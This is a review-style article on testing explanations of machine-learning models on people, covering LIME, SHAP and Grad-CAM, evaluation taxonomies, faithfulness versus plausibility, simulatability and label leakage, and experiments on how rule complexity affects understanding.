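# Testing explanations of AI models on people: simulatability, user studies and measures of explanation quality

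## What it means to test an explanation on people

An explanation of a machine-learning model is a text, a picture or a simplified model meant to help a person understand why the model gives its outputs. Researchers can score an explanation with a formula, or show it to people and record what they do, say or predict. Studies with people have measured different things under the name "interpretability": whether people can predict the model's outputs, whether they find the explanation convincing, whether they understand the system or only feel that they do, and whether the explanation helps them make better decisions.

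In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested explanations on people using a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that they had deliberately trained badly. It was meant to tell wolves from huskies, but they chose its 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students were asked whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then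 saw the same photographs with explanations, which marked the patches of each picture that had most influenced the output, and answered the questions again.

Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards. Three independent evaluators read the students' answers and found that the number who named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the sample is small. They also had no comparison group that looked at the ten photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The drop in trust was the right result because the classifier was bad, so experimenters who counted rising trust as success would have judged the same explanations a failure.

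### Kinds of explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, acknowledge that there is no agreed formal definition of an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues use a working definition of an explanation as text or visuals that give a qualitative understanding of how the parts of an input, such as words or patches of an image, relate to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat every explanation as a simpler model that approximates the original. A very simple model is its own best explanation, but nobody could read a deep neural network, so any readable explanation of one has to leave something out.

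A local explanation concerns one output, for example why a bank's model rejected a particular loan application. A global explanation concerns patterns in the model as a whole. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) places class explanations between the two. These summarise the model for one output category. A local explanation may be accurate for its own input but misleading for others, since a feature that matters in one photograph may be irrelevant in the next.

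A clear model is one whose internals the user can see, such as a linear regression shown with its coefficients. With a black-box model, the user sees only its inputs and outputs. The same model can be clear or black-box depending on what is displayed. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed some participants a regression with its coefficients and others the same regression without them. For black boxes, researchers usually use post-hoc methods, which produce an explanation after the model has been trained.

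Many post-hoc methods yield a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. If a model predicts flu from a patient's record, "sneeze" and "headache" might get positive scores and "no fatigue" a negative one. A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn over an image or a text. Three methods come up again and again in experiments on people:

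- LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced and used for the huskies, makes many altered copies of one input by switching parts of it off, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, gives each feature the average change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, taken over every possible order of revealing the features.
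- Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, devised for image networks, measures how strongly the score for a category such as "dog" responds to each feature map in the network's last convolutional layer, and adds the maps up with those weights into a coarse heat map.

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP explanations have the same mathematical form:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

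Here z′ᵢ is 1 if part i of the input is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the score for that part, φ₀ is a starting value, and the sum g approximates the output of the real model. The two methods estimate the scores in different ways. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that a user can't see in a bar chart of the scores.

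### Three levels of evaluation

The husky experiment used real people but not a real task, since no participant needed to tell wolves from huskies. Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy classifies evaluations by whether they use real people and real tasks, and most later work has kept their terms.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the people and on the task they are meant for. If the explanations are for doctors who diagnose a certain disease, then doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations. This is expensive because it requires experts' time and careful experimental design, but it directly tests whether the system serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a comparison with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other people with the same task. Madsen and colleagues observe that researchers in language processing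 rarely run such studies, because they take a long time and apply to only one setting.

Human-grounded evaluation keeps real people but simplifies the task. Laypeople can take part, so experimenters can recruit more participants at lower cost, and they can control conditions that they could not control in a hospital. For example, an abstract task of fixed difficulty is better than a ward round for finding out which kinds of explanation people understand under severe time pressure. Such a study cannot show by itself that its result holds for the real decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it an open problem which features of the real task a simplified one must preserve.

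Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula instead of participants, such as a count of the features in an explanation or the depth of a decision tree. It costs little, and it suits methods that are still immature or settings where experiments on people would be unethical. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME this way. They trained simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so that they knew which features mattered, and found that LIME recovered over 90 per cent of them. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution of the form above satisfies three formal properties that they consider desirable, one of which is that the scores add up exactly to the model's output. Neither result shows whether a reader would learn anything from the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a formula a good stand-in only once experiments with people have shown that it tracks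 what people can do.

Their practical rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. A paper that claims to help doctors should be evaluated with doctors, or at least with people doing something close to a doctor's task. A paper about finding sparser models can be evaluated by counting features, provided it claims only that the models are sparser.

For human-grounded studies they list three tasks, which the husky classifier can illustrate:

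1. **Forced choice.** People see two explanations and pick the better one. Offered one picture that highlights the snow and another that highlights the animal's muzzle, someone who knew nothing about the classifier would probably choose the muzzle, and would be wrong.
2. **Forward simulation.** People see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For a husky on snow, the right prediction is "wolf".
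3. **Counterfactual simulation.** People see an input, an explanation and an output, and work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In this case the answer is to take away the snow. Variants of the task ask how the output would change after a given alteration.

Forced choice records a preference. The simulation tasks have an answer key, namely the model's own behaviour.

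Experimenters were using tasks of this sort before the taxonomy existed. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) studied topic models, programs that extract "topics" from a large collection of documents, each topic being a list of words with probabilities attached. People had generally assumed that the topics meant something. To check, Chang and colleagues devised a task called word intrusion. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that its rarity would not give it away. Then they shuffled the six words and asked people which did not belong. In *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, the intruder is obviously *apple*, but when a topic has no coherent theme, people can only guess.

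The score, called model precision, is the share of people who pick the planted word. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, judged each set of words, for 7 to 15 cents per job of ten tasks. The topics came from three kinds of model, each fitted with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. In one topic, with the words *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal* and *republican*, 87.5 per cent of the workers picked *taxis* as the planted word, although the model had put it in the topic.

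Topic modellers usually compared their models by held-out likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts documents it has not seen. The correlated topic model, one of the three, generally scored best on this measure, but its topics did worst with the workers. Across all the models, higher likelihood tended to go with lower precision, so choosing a model by likelihood would often have meant choosing less readable topics.

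Doshi-Velez and Kim count word intrusion as a form of forward simulation because people have to tell the model's true output from a corrupted one. The task doesn't quite fit that category. The workers learned nothing about the model that they could apply to a new document, and a high score shows only that the model's topics resemble groupings people already have.

### Interpretability as a latent property

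A formula for model quality can conflict with people's performance, which raises the question of which one reflects interpretability. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues answer that researchers can neither measure nor adjust interpretability directly. Researchers can change the number of features in a model, its complexity, whether its coefficients are visible, or the design of the screen. They can then record how well people predict the model's outputs, how closely they follow its advice, or whether they can debug it. Interpretability is a latent property, whose existence researchers infer from how the things they change affect the behaviour they record.

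Calling a model interpretable because it has few features, or because its designers find it easy to read, assumes something that should be tested by experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that users' behaviour should determine whether a model is interpretable. A change to a model may improve one kind of behaviour but leave another the same or make it worse. In their experiments, people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. They found a model with few features and visible coefficients the easiest to predict, but they did not follow it more closely when that would have helped them, and seeing the coefficients made them worse at correcting the model's large mistakes.

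Results like these are somewhat hard to reconcile with a single latent property, which would have to go up and down at the same time. Each behaviour may also depend on other things. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, with people too busy with coefficients to notice how odd some of the apartments were. Alternatively, there may be several latent properties. Doshi-Velez and Kim lean towards this view and imagine a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and people's performance in the cells. A statistical analysis of the table could extract the dimensions that matter. They guess that these include the time available, the user's expertise, whether the question is local or global, and the number and form of the units in the explanation. Filling even one cell takes a study in a real application, so the table is more a way of thinking about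 the problem than a plan. On either account, a good result on one measure is evidence only about that measure unless there is a reason to extend it to another.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can also please people and be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness, also known as fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, or how closely it matches the reasons they would give. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will probably produce plausible ones, but they may not describe the model it is supposed to explain. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge consults a model that predicts reoffending and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for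 an accurate account of how the model made its prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation is convincing whether or not the model is right.

Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, follow the model when they saw them, and get more answers right. The highlights would usefully teach them when to trust the model, even though they have nothing to do with which words the model used.

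The tests of Grad-CAM show how researchers can examine usefulness and faithfulness separately. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs containing two kinds of object and asked 43 Mechanical Turk workers which of the two a given map depicted. The workers were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper version of the method, and 44.44 per cent with an older technique, guided backpropagation. Another old technique, deconvolution, reached 53.33 per cent, although the researchers thought its maps less attractive than those of guided backpropagation, so a map's appearance was a poor guide even to this simple kind of usefulness. They tested faithfulness without people, by masking patches of 2,510 images, recording how much the network's score changed, and correlating the changes with the maps. The rank correlation was higher for Guided Grad-CAM (0.261) than for guided backpropagation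 (0.168), but still weak, and masking is only one way of finding out what a network relies on.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation method will be perfectly faithful, because every readable explanation of a complex model loses information. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. They also hold that human judgement should play no part in assessing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

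This argument is convincing for ratings and preferences but less so for prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves mention forward simulation as a way to test fidelity when an explanation is not a program that can run by itself. A person uses the explanation to predict the model's output, and the researcher compares the prediction with the real output, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation is true. However, people can often predict the output without the explanation. In the husky experiment, eight of the ten outputs matched the animal in the photograph, so a student who ignored the explanations and named the animal would have predicted eight outputs correctly.

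## Simulatability: can people predict what the model will do?

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output, whether or not that output is correct. To measure it, experimenters have to separate what people know about the model from what they know about the task.

### From working through a model to predicting it

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable in the strict sense if a person can contemplate the whole of it at once. Given an input and the model's parameters, the person must be able to work through every calculation needed to produce the output, and do so in a reasonable time. Somebody with a pencil can do this for a linear model with five features, but not for a network with millions of parameters.

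Simulatability depends on a model's size, not its type. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a very deep tree or a linear model with a huge number of features may be harder to work through than a compact neural network. Size can mean either the size of the whole model or the amount of computation needed for one prediction. A decision tree may have thousands of nodes, but a person could classify an input by following a single path from the root to a leaf, without understanding the whole tree. Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thinks that human cognition is limited enough to keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude.

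Later experimenters use a behavioural sense of the term. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, by whatever method. The husky classifier is simulatable in this sense but not in Lipton's, because someone who has noticed that it relies on snow can predict its outputs at a glance, but could not realistically work through its calculations for even one photograph. Lipton's sense is more demanding, since anyone who can work through a model can also predict it, given time.

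In the behavioural sense, simulatability also depends on more than the model. A specialist may be able to predict a classifier's outputs when a layperson can't, or people may be able to predict them only on easy inputs. A simulatability score therefore means little unless it is reported with who made the predictions, on which inputs, and with what explanation.

### The score and its target

The usual score for an explanation is the difference it makes:

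gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without the explanation

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the person correctly predicts the model's output. If people predict 62 per cent of the outputs without an explanation and 70 per cent with one, the gain is 8 percentage points. A gain near zero means the explanation did not help or people had little left to learn. A negative gain means the explanation misled them. Hong and Roth (2026) use this score in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses it, but with a trained model making the predictions in place of people.

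Some experimenters report accuracy alone and compare it with chance. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI system's decisions on 20 test items in two equally common categories, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Chance is an adequate baseline if participants know nothing relevant to the task, but it is too low if they do.

Participants' predictions are scored against the model's output rather than the true label, and the two differ only when the model errs. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 80 out of 100 right. A participant who judges every review correctly, but has never seen the classifier at work, can give the true label each time and score 80 per cent. If the experimenters choose test items so that the classifier is wrong on half of them, the same strategy scores 50 per cent, no better than random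 guessing. A participant who has worked out that the classifier misses sarcasm can correctly predict that it will label a sarcastic negative review "positive". Scoring against the true label would count this prediction as a mistake, even though it shows the knowledge the experiment is meant to measure.

People asked to predict a model's answer can easily start giving their own instead, so the instructions have to be explicit. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, described a language model to participants as a "robot" and told them to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own.

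### Isolating the effect of the explanation

In many earlier experiments, the explanation could contain the answer. For example, a LIME explanation can include the model's predicted probability for an input, which gives away the output that participants are asked to predict for that input. Hase and Bansal therefore explained some inputs and tested people on others. They also measured everyone's accuracy before showing any explanations, chose test items so that the model was wrong on half of them, and made people answer every item. If people could skip items, a method whose explanations were each valid for only a few inputs would look better than it was.

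Their forward simulation test had four stages:

1. Participants studied 16 inputs, each with its true label and the model's output.
2. In the pre-test, they put these examples away and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. In the learning phase, they went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. In the post-test, they predicted the outputs for the new inputs again, with no explanations in view.

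In the counterfactual version, which was shorter, participants saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an edited copy of the input, and predicted the output for the edited copy. They then repeated the items with an explanation of the model's output for the original input. Each edit had a 50 per cent chance of leaving the output unchanged. This variant is easier to run and mark at scale than the main version proposed by Doshi-Velez and Kim, in which people find the edit themselves.

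Hase and Bansal used two kinds of data. The text data were single-sentence excerpts from film reviews, which a neural network classified as positive or negative with 80.93 per cent accuracy. The tabular data were census-style records of individuals, from which a small network with two hidden layers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 83.49 per cent accuracy. The experiment compared five explanation methods:

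- **LIME**, with five features and their weights.
- **Anchor**, which finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model very probably gives the same output.
- **Prototype**, a network that classifies an input by the most similar of its stored cases, and shows that case together with the features that mattered to the match. It is a model in its own right, while the other methods explain an existing one.
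- **Decision boundary**, which shows a similar input that gets the opposite output, and the edits that lead to it one at a time.
- **Composite**, a combination of the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten came back for a second test with different data and a different method, and the experimenters ended up with 39 tests and 2,166 responses. Before seeing explanations, people correctly predicted 62.67 per cent of the outputs for text and 70.74 per cent for tabular data. The table shows the change in accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points, with the margin of the 95 per cent confidence interval. The first two columns split the responses by type of data, and the last two split the same responses by type of test.

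| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

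Only the two results in bold are statistically significant: LIME on tabular data (p = 0.014) and Prototype on the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Even these could be false positives, since twenty comparisons at the 5 per cent level would produce one on average if no explanation helped at all. But most of the margins of error are too wide to rule out a useful effect of ten points, and Hase and Bansal say that other methods may work even though they couldn't show it. The experiment is better evidence that nobody should assume an explanation helps than that any particular method fails.

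Everyone took the post-test after the pre-test, on the same items, and in the forward version they studied the same 16 examples again before the post-test. No group went through both rounds without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain. This casts more doubt on the two positive results than on the many null ones.

Two of the counterfactual items show how an explanation can help or fail. The model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edit changed "sucks" to "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME gave those two words positive weights and "sucks" a small negative one, which suggests that the output would stay positive, and it did. With LIME or Prototype, five of six responses were right, up from three of six in the pre-test. The model also rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched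 to negative when the edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" was present, so it no longer applied after the edit. LIME gave all the edited words tiny weights. Only seven of 13 responses were right, and no method did better than the pre-test.

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not predict who would get an item right. Moving from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for tabular data. An association may exist, but an experimenter could not have relied on ratings alone to tell which explanations were good.

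Prototype's results suggest that forward and counterfactual tests may favour different methods. In the forward test, people had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, which some complained was hard, while in the counterfactual test they had the explanation in front of them. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that robust explanations, which change little when the input changes slightly, were best for counterfactual simulation, while sparse explanations, which mention few features, were best for forward simulation under time pressure. Without time pressure, sparse explanations were as good as faithful ones for forward simulation. A gain on one test is therefore weak evidence of a gain on the other.

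### Saliency maps and the model's mistakes

Images pose a harder problem because a person has to apply what a heat map shows in one picture to another where the object has a different size, position and angle. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could do this with an image network that detected 20 kinds of object. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a category's score backwards through the network's layers and divides it among the pixels.

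Sixty-four people with a technical background took part online. For each of 14 pictures, they predicted whether the network would detect a cat or, in half of the cases, a horse. They could consult 12 similar pictures with the network's outputs: six correct detections, three missed animals and three false alarms. In a crossed design, half of the participants saw saliency maps beside these examples, and half saw the network's numerical scores. Nobody saw a map of the picture they had to predict, so the map could not reveal the answer. Participants earned 50 pence for each correct prediction on top of a fixed payment.

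People who saw the maps correctly predicted 60.7 per cent of the network's outputs, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who did not (p = 0.045). Showing people the scores made no significant difference. The 5.6-point gain is modest, and both groups did worse on average than if they had answered "yes" every time. That would have scored 71.4 per cent, because the network detected an animal, rightly or wrongly, in ten of the 14 pictures.

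Participants' main error was overestimating the network. They predicted that it would be right in 67.3 per cent of cases, but it was right in only 42.9 per cent. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4 per cent of its correct detections, but only 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues report that participants who saw maps correctly predicted 49.2 per cent of false alarms and 43.8 per cent of misses. These figures are above the overall averages, which suggests that the maps helped mostly where the network erred, though accuracy was still below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers warn that their design does not support firm conclusions about kinds of error, because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks and included no pictures in which the network correctly found nothing.

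The maps did change what people noticed. When asked which features the network was sensitive to, participants with maps mostly named things that a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or outlines. These made up 83.9 per cent of the features they mentioned, against 54.6 per cent for participants without maps. They named background, colour and image quality less often. But a map of where the network found evidence does not show how much the score would drop if a horse's legs were missing, and it cannot highlight lighting or contrast, which belong to no particular pixel, so people may learn what a network responds to without being able to predict what it will do.

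These experiments used the small networks of their time, and newer results are mixed. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human participants to predict the outputs of text classifiers. For three of the four language models, the gains from attributions, written justifications and lists of the concepts a classifier had learned were all small compared with the variation between settings. Hong and Roth, however, found that people predicted a language model's behavior better after reading its self-explanations.

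### Label leakage

If people can see the explanation for an input while predicting the model's output on it, the explanation may give that output away. Written explanations often do this. One question in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the choices are "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The model's explanation is that if you run too hard you are likely to be exhausted. A reader who hasn't seen the question can tell from this that the model chose "exhaustion", but learns almost nothing about how the model chooses.

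Label leakage occurs when an explanation gives away the model's output, so that people can predict it without understanding the model. Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a defect in itself, because they estimate that explanations written by people also give away the answer about 85 per cent of the time in a set of common-sense questions, and about 97 per cent of the time in a set of tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. But a high simulatability score may come from leakage alone.

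Their remedy is to compute the gain separately for explanations that leak and explanations that do not. It requires three predictions for every input: one from the input alone, one from the input with the explanation, and one from the explanation alone. If the prediction from the explanation alone is right, they count the explanation as leaking. The gain for a single input is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted score is the plain average of the two groups' mean gains:

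LAS = ½ (mean gain on leaking inputs + mean gain on non-leaking inputs)

Suppose that 80 of 100 inputs have explanations that leak the answer, which raise accuracy by 30 points, and 20 have non-leaking ones, which lower it by 5. The raw gain is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−5) = 23 points. The adjusted gain, which weights the two groups equally, is (30 − 5) / 2 = 12.5 points. The non-leaking explanations reduced accuracy, but this has little effect on the raw gain because there are so few of them.

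The adjustment can change whether explanations count as helpful. On the sentence task, the predictor got 93.72 per cent of one model's outputs right when given its explanations, but the adjusted score was −15.83 points because the explanations that did not leak the output tended to mislead the predictor. Human-written explanations scored +4.31 points on that task and +14.73 on the common-sense questions.

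One problem with leakage adjustment is that it gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight, however many there are of each. On the sentence task, the 3 per cent of human explanations that do not leak therefore determine half of the score. The leakage test is also crude. With three possible answers, a guess from the explanation will be right about a third of the time, and the explanation will then count as leaking. An explanation informative enough for the answer to follow from its content will also count as leaking. When Hase and colleagues tried finer grades of leakage, their estimates typically changed by less than a point.

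The researchers made most of these predictions with a trained language model in place of a person, and three of them then made predictions themselves for 600 inputs. The human and automatic verdicts on leakage agreed fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.53), but the gains for single inputs agreed less well (0.29). When Mechanical Turk workers rated the explanations for quality, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. The adjusted gain for an input had little to do with its explanation's rating. A researcher who picks explanations by their ratings may therefore be picking the ones that leak.

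The more thorough fix is to separate the explained inputs from the test inputs, as in the two 2020 experiments on film reviews, incomes and animal photographs, but even that can fail. Poché and colleagues replaced category names with labels like "Class_0" so that the language models could not use prior knowledge of surgeons and dentists. They then tried a dummy explanation that only named the real category behind each label. It scored higher than every real concept-based explanation method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy in any test of this kind, as a baseline that real explanations should beat.

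### Three hard cases

A person can sometimes predict a model well from knowledge of the task alone. A good radiologist, for example, will predict most outputs of a good X-ray classifier without having learned anything about the classifier. This is a serious problem for measuring simulatability by accuracy alone. Measuring the gain in accuracy addresses it by subtracting what the radiologist could predict beforehand. Choosing more items on which the model errs also removes most of the advantage of knowing the correct diagnosis.

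Predictors can still score well from knowledge of the task alone, because people and models can make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Poché and colleagues, language models given only the task description and the category names scored above 70 per cent on several sets of texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the items, so always giving the true answer would have scored 50 per cent. To reach 70, a predictor has to match at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors, and these predictors did so without seeing any of its outputs. Explanations made the clearest difference on easily confused emotions such as anger and annoyance, where knowing the task helped less. Poché and colleagues therefore advise using unfamiliar or difficult tasks.

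An explanation can also raise the gain by teaching people about the task. Hong and Roth checked for this by swapping explanations between models. They had a language model predict how Llama, another language model, would answer questions about a passage. Providing Llama's written reasoning on an earlier question raised exact matches by 24.0 points. The same reasoning raised exact matches for other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. So about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama, and presumably came from information about the passage. The swap is a good check because it shows how much of a gain is specific to the model being explained, and experimenters could also use it with human participants.

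Explanations are also hard to compare when the model is nearly always right. If it is right 98 per cent of the time and people know the correct answers, they can predict 98 per cent of its outputs by giving those answers. Even a perfect explanation can then add only two percentage points, so an excellent explanation and a useless one will get almost the same score. Hong and Roth saw a milder form of this problem with two language models as predictors. The stronger one predicted more outputs correctly without explanations and gained about 15 points from them, while the weaker one gained about 30 from the same explanations.

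The best argument for a test in which half the model's outputs are errors is that people need to predict when an accurate model will fail. If a model is right 98 per cent of the time, someone who predicts every correct output but only 30 per cent of the errors will score 98.6 per cent on ordinary inputs and 65 per cent on the balanced test. The lower score leaves room for an explanation to improve it, but it does not estimate how often the person will be right in practice. To work that out, a reader needs the person's accuracy on correct outputs and on errors separately. People can also predict an accurate model by working out the right answer themselves, but only on tasks they can do. On other tasks, the model's high accuracy does not help them predict its outputs.

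The hardest case is a person who predicts outputs correctly from a false account of the mechanism. For example, the husky classifier responded to snow or any light background at the bottom of the picture. Someone who wrongly believes that it recognises snow will still predict its output correctly on every winter photograph, and the explanation that led to this belief will score well on forward simulation.

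A defender of simulatability can answer that the test inputs were too narrow. If the husky is shown on a pale carpet, someone who thinks the classifier relies on snow will predict "husky", but the classifier will output "wolf". Counterfactual tests are designed to create such cases, and the more varied the alterations, the more false explanations they expose. A false explanation that gives the right prediction for every input anyone will ever try is good enough for many purposes, such as knowing when to distrust the classifier. Hong and Roth take this approach to language models. They accept that a model's self-explanations may not reflect how it reached its answer, and ask whether those explanations still help people predict what the model will do.

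This defence requires giving up the claim that correct predictions show a person knows how the model works. Two mechanisms can produce the same outputs, and no test of prediction can show which of them a person has in mind. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* therefore treats prediction as a minimal requirement and only one of the abilities that make up understanding. The other abilities matter when someone wants to change the model. Suppose an engineer thinks the classifier recognises snow, when it actually responds to any pale background. The engineer might retrain it on huskies in snow and believe the fault is fixed, but the classifier could still call every husky on a pale carpet a wolf.

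## What makes a model easy or hard to predict

To make a model easier for people to predict, researchers usually try to make it smaller. In *Interpretable DNFs*, for example, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel consider a classifier interpretable if each of its decisions has an explanation small enough for a user to understand easily. One way to get a small model is to train it with a regulariser, a penalty that grows with the model's complexity. A penalised model may fit the data less well, so designers need to know which kinds of complexity are worth penalising. A rule-based model can have many rules, long rules or rules that overlap, and it isn't obvious which of these makes it hard to follow.

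Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether smaller models are easier to predict or understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted models with fewer features more accurately. But *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites three other studies in which larger models could be easier to understand. The studies used different models, tasks and subject matter, any of which might explain the conflicting results.

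### Length, new concepts and repetition

A decision set is a collection of if-then rules. A reader finds the rule that applies to a case and reads off the output. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, wrote decision sets by hand to vary one kind of complexity while holding the others fixed. They told participants that a machine-learning system had worked out what various aliens liked to eat in various settings or, in a parallel version, which drugs suited the aliens' symptoms. Participants had to use the rules because they had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat and each question concerned a different alien.

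Here is a small decision set, modelled on an example in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the technical report on the experiments by Lage and colleagues:

1. calm, or nodding and sunny → spices, or vegetables and grains
2. laughing, or rainy and grumpy → dairy

Suppose an alien is nodding and grumpy on a sunny day. In the simulation task, participants see these three observations and choose what the system would recommend. Rule 1 applies because the alien is nodding and the day is sunny. Rule 2 doesn't apply because the alien isn't laughing and there is no rain, so the answer is spices, or vegetables with grains. In the verification task, participants see a recommendation, such as cinnamon, and check it against the rules. Cinnamon is correct because it is a spice. In the counterfactual task, one observation changes and participants decide whether the recommendation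 is still correct. If "sunny" becomes "rainy", rule 2 applies instead of rule 1, so the system would recommend dairy and cinnamon is no longer correct.

Narayanan and colleagues used only verification and recruited 600 workers on Mechanical Turk. Lage and colleagues used all three tasks and recruited 900. Both teams varied three kinds of complexity:

- **Size:** the number of lines, from 2 to 10, and the number of terms in each output, either 2 or 5.
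- **New concepts:** intermediate terms that other rules then use. One line might define "windy" as checking the news or coughing. In a second condition, the rules never used the name and spelled out the definition wherever it was needed.
- **Repetition:** how often the observed conditions appeared in the rules.

The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. Bold figures are statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

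| Change | Narayanan and colleagues, food | Narayanan and colleagues, drugs | Lage and colleagues, food | Lage and colleagues, drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | **+3.8** | **+3.3** | +1.0 | **+1.2** |
| One more output term | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | **+2.4** |
| One more new concept | **+8.4** | **+4.6** | **+5.9** | **+6.0** |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | **−15.3** | **−11.8** | **−7.9** | **−13.0** |
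| One more repetition | **+2.4** | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

New concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did, and repetition had little effect. Lage and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers had concentrated on keeping rules from overlapping, which is much the same as limiting repetition. This evidence suggests they were penalising the wrong thing. The ranking is more reliable than the number of seconds, since each extra line added roughly three times as much time in the first study as in the second, although the materials were nearly the same. The 2019 publications are also inconsistent, because the text attributes the significant effects of size to the food version while the regression table shows them in the drug version.

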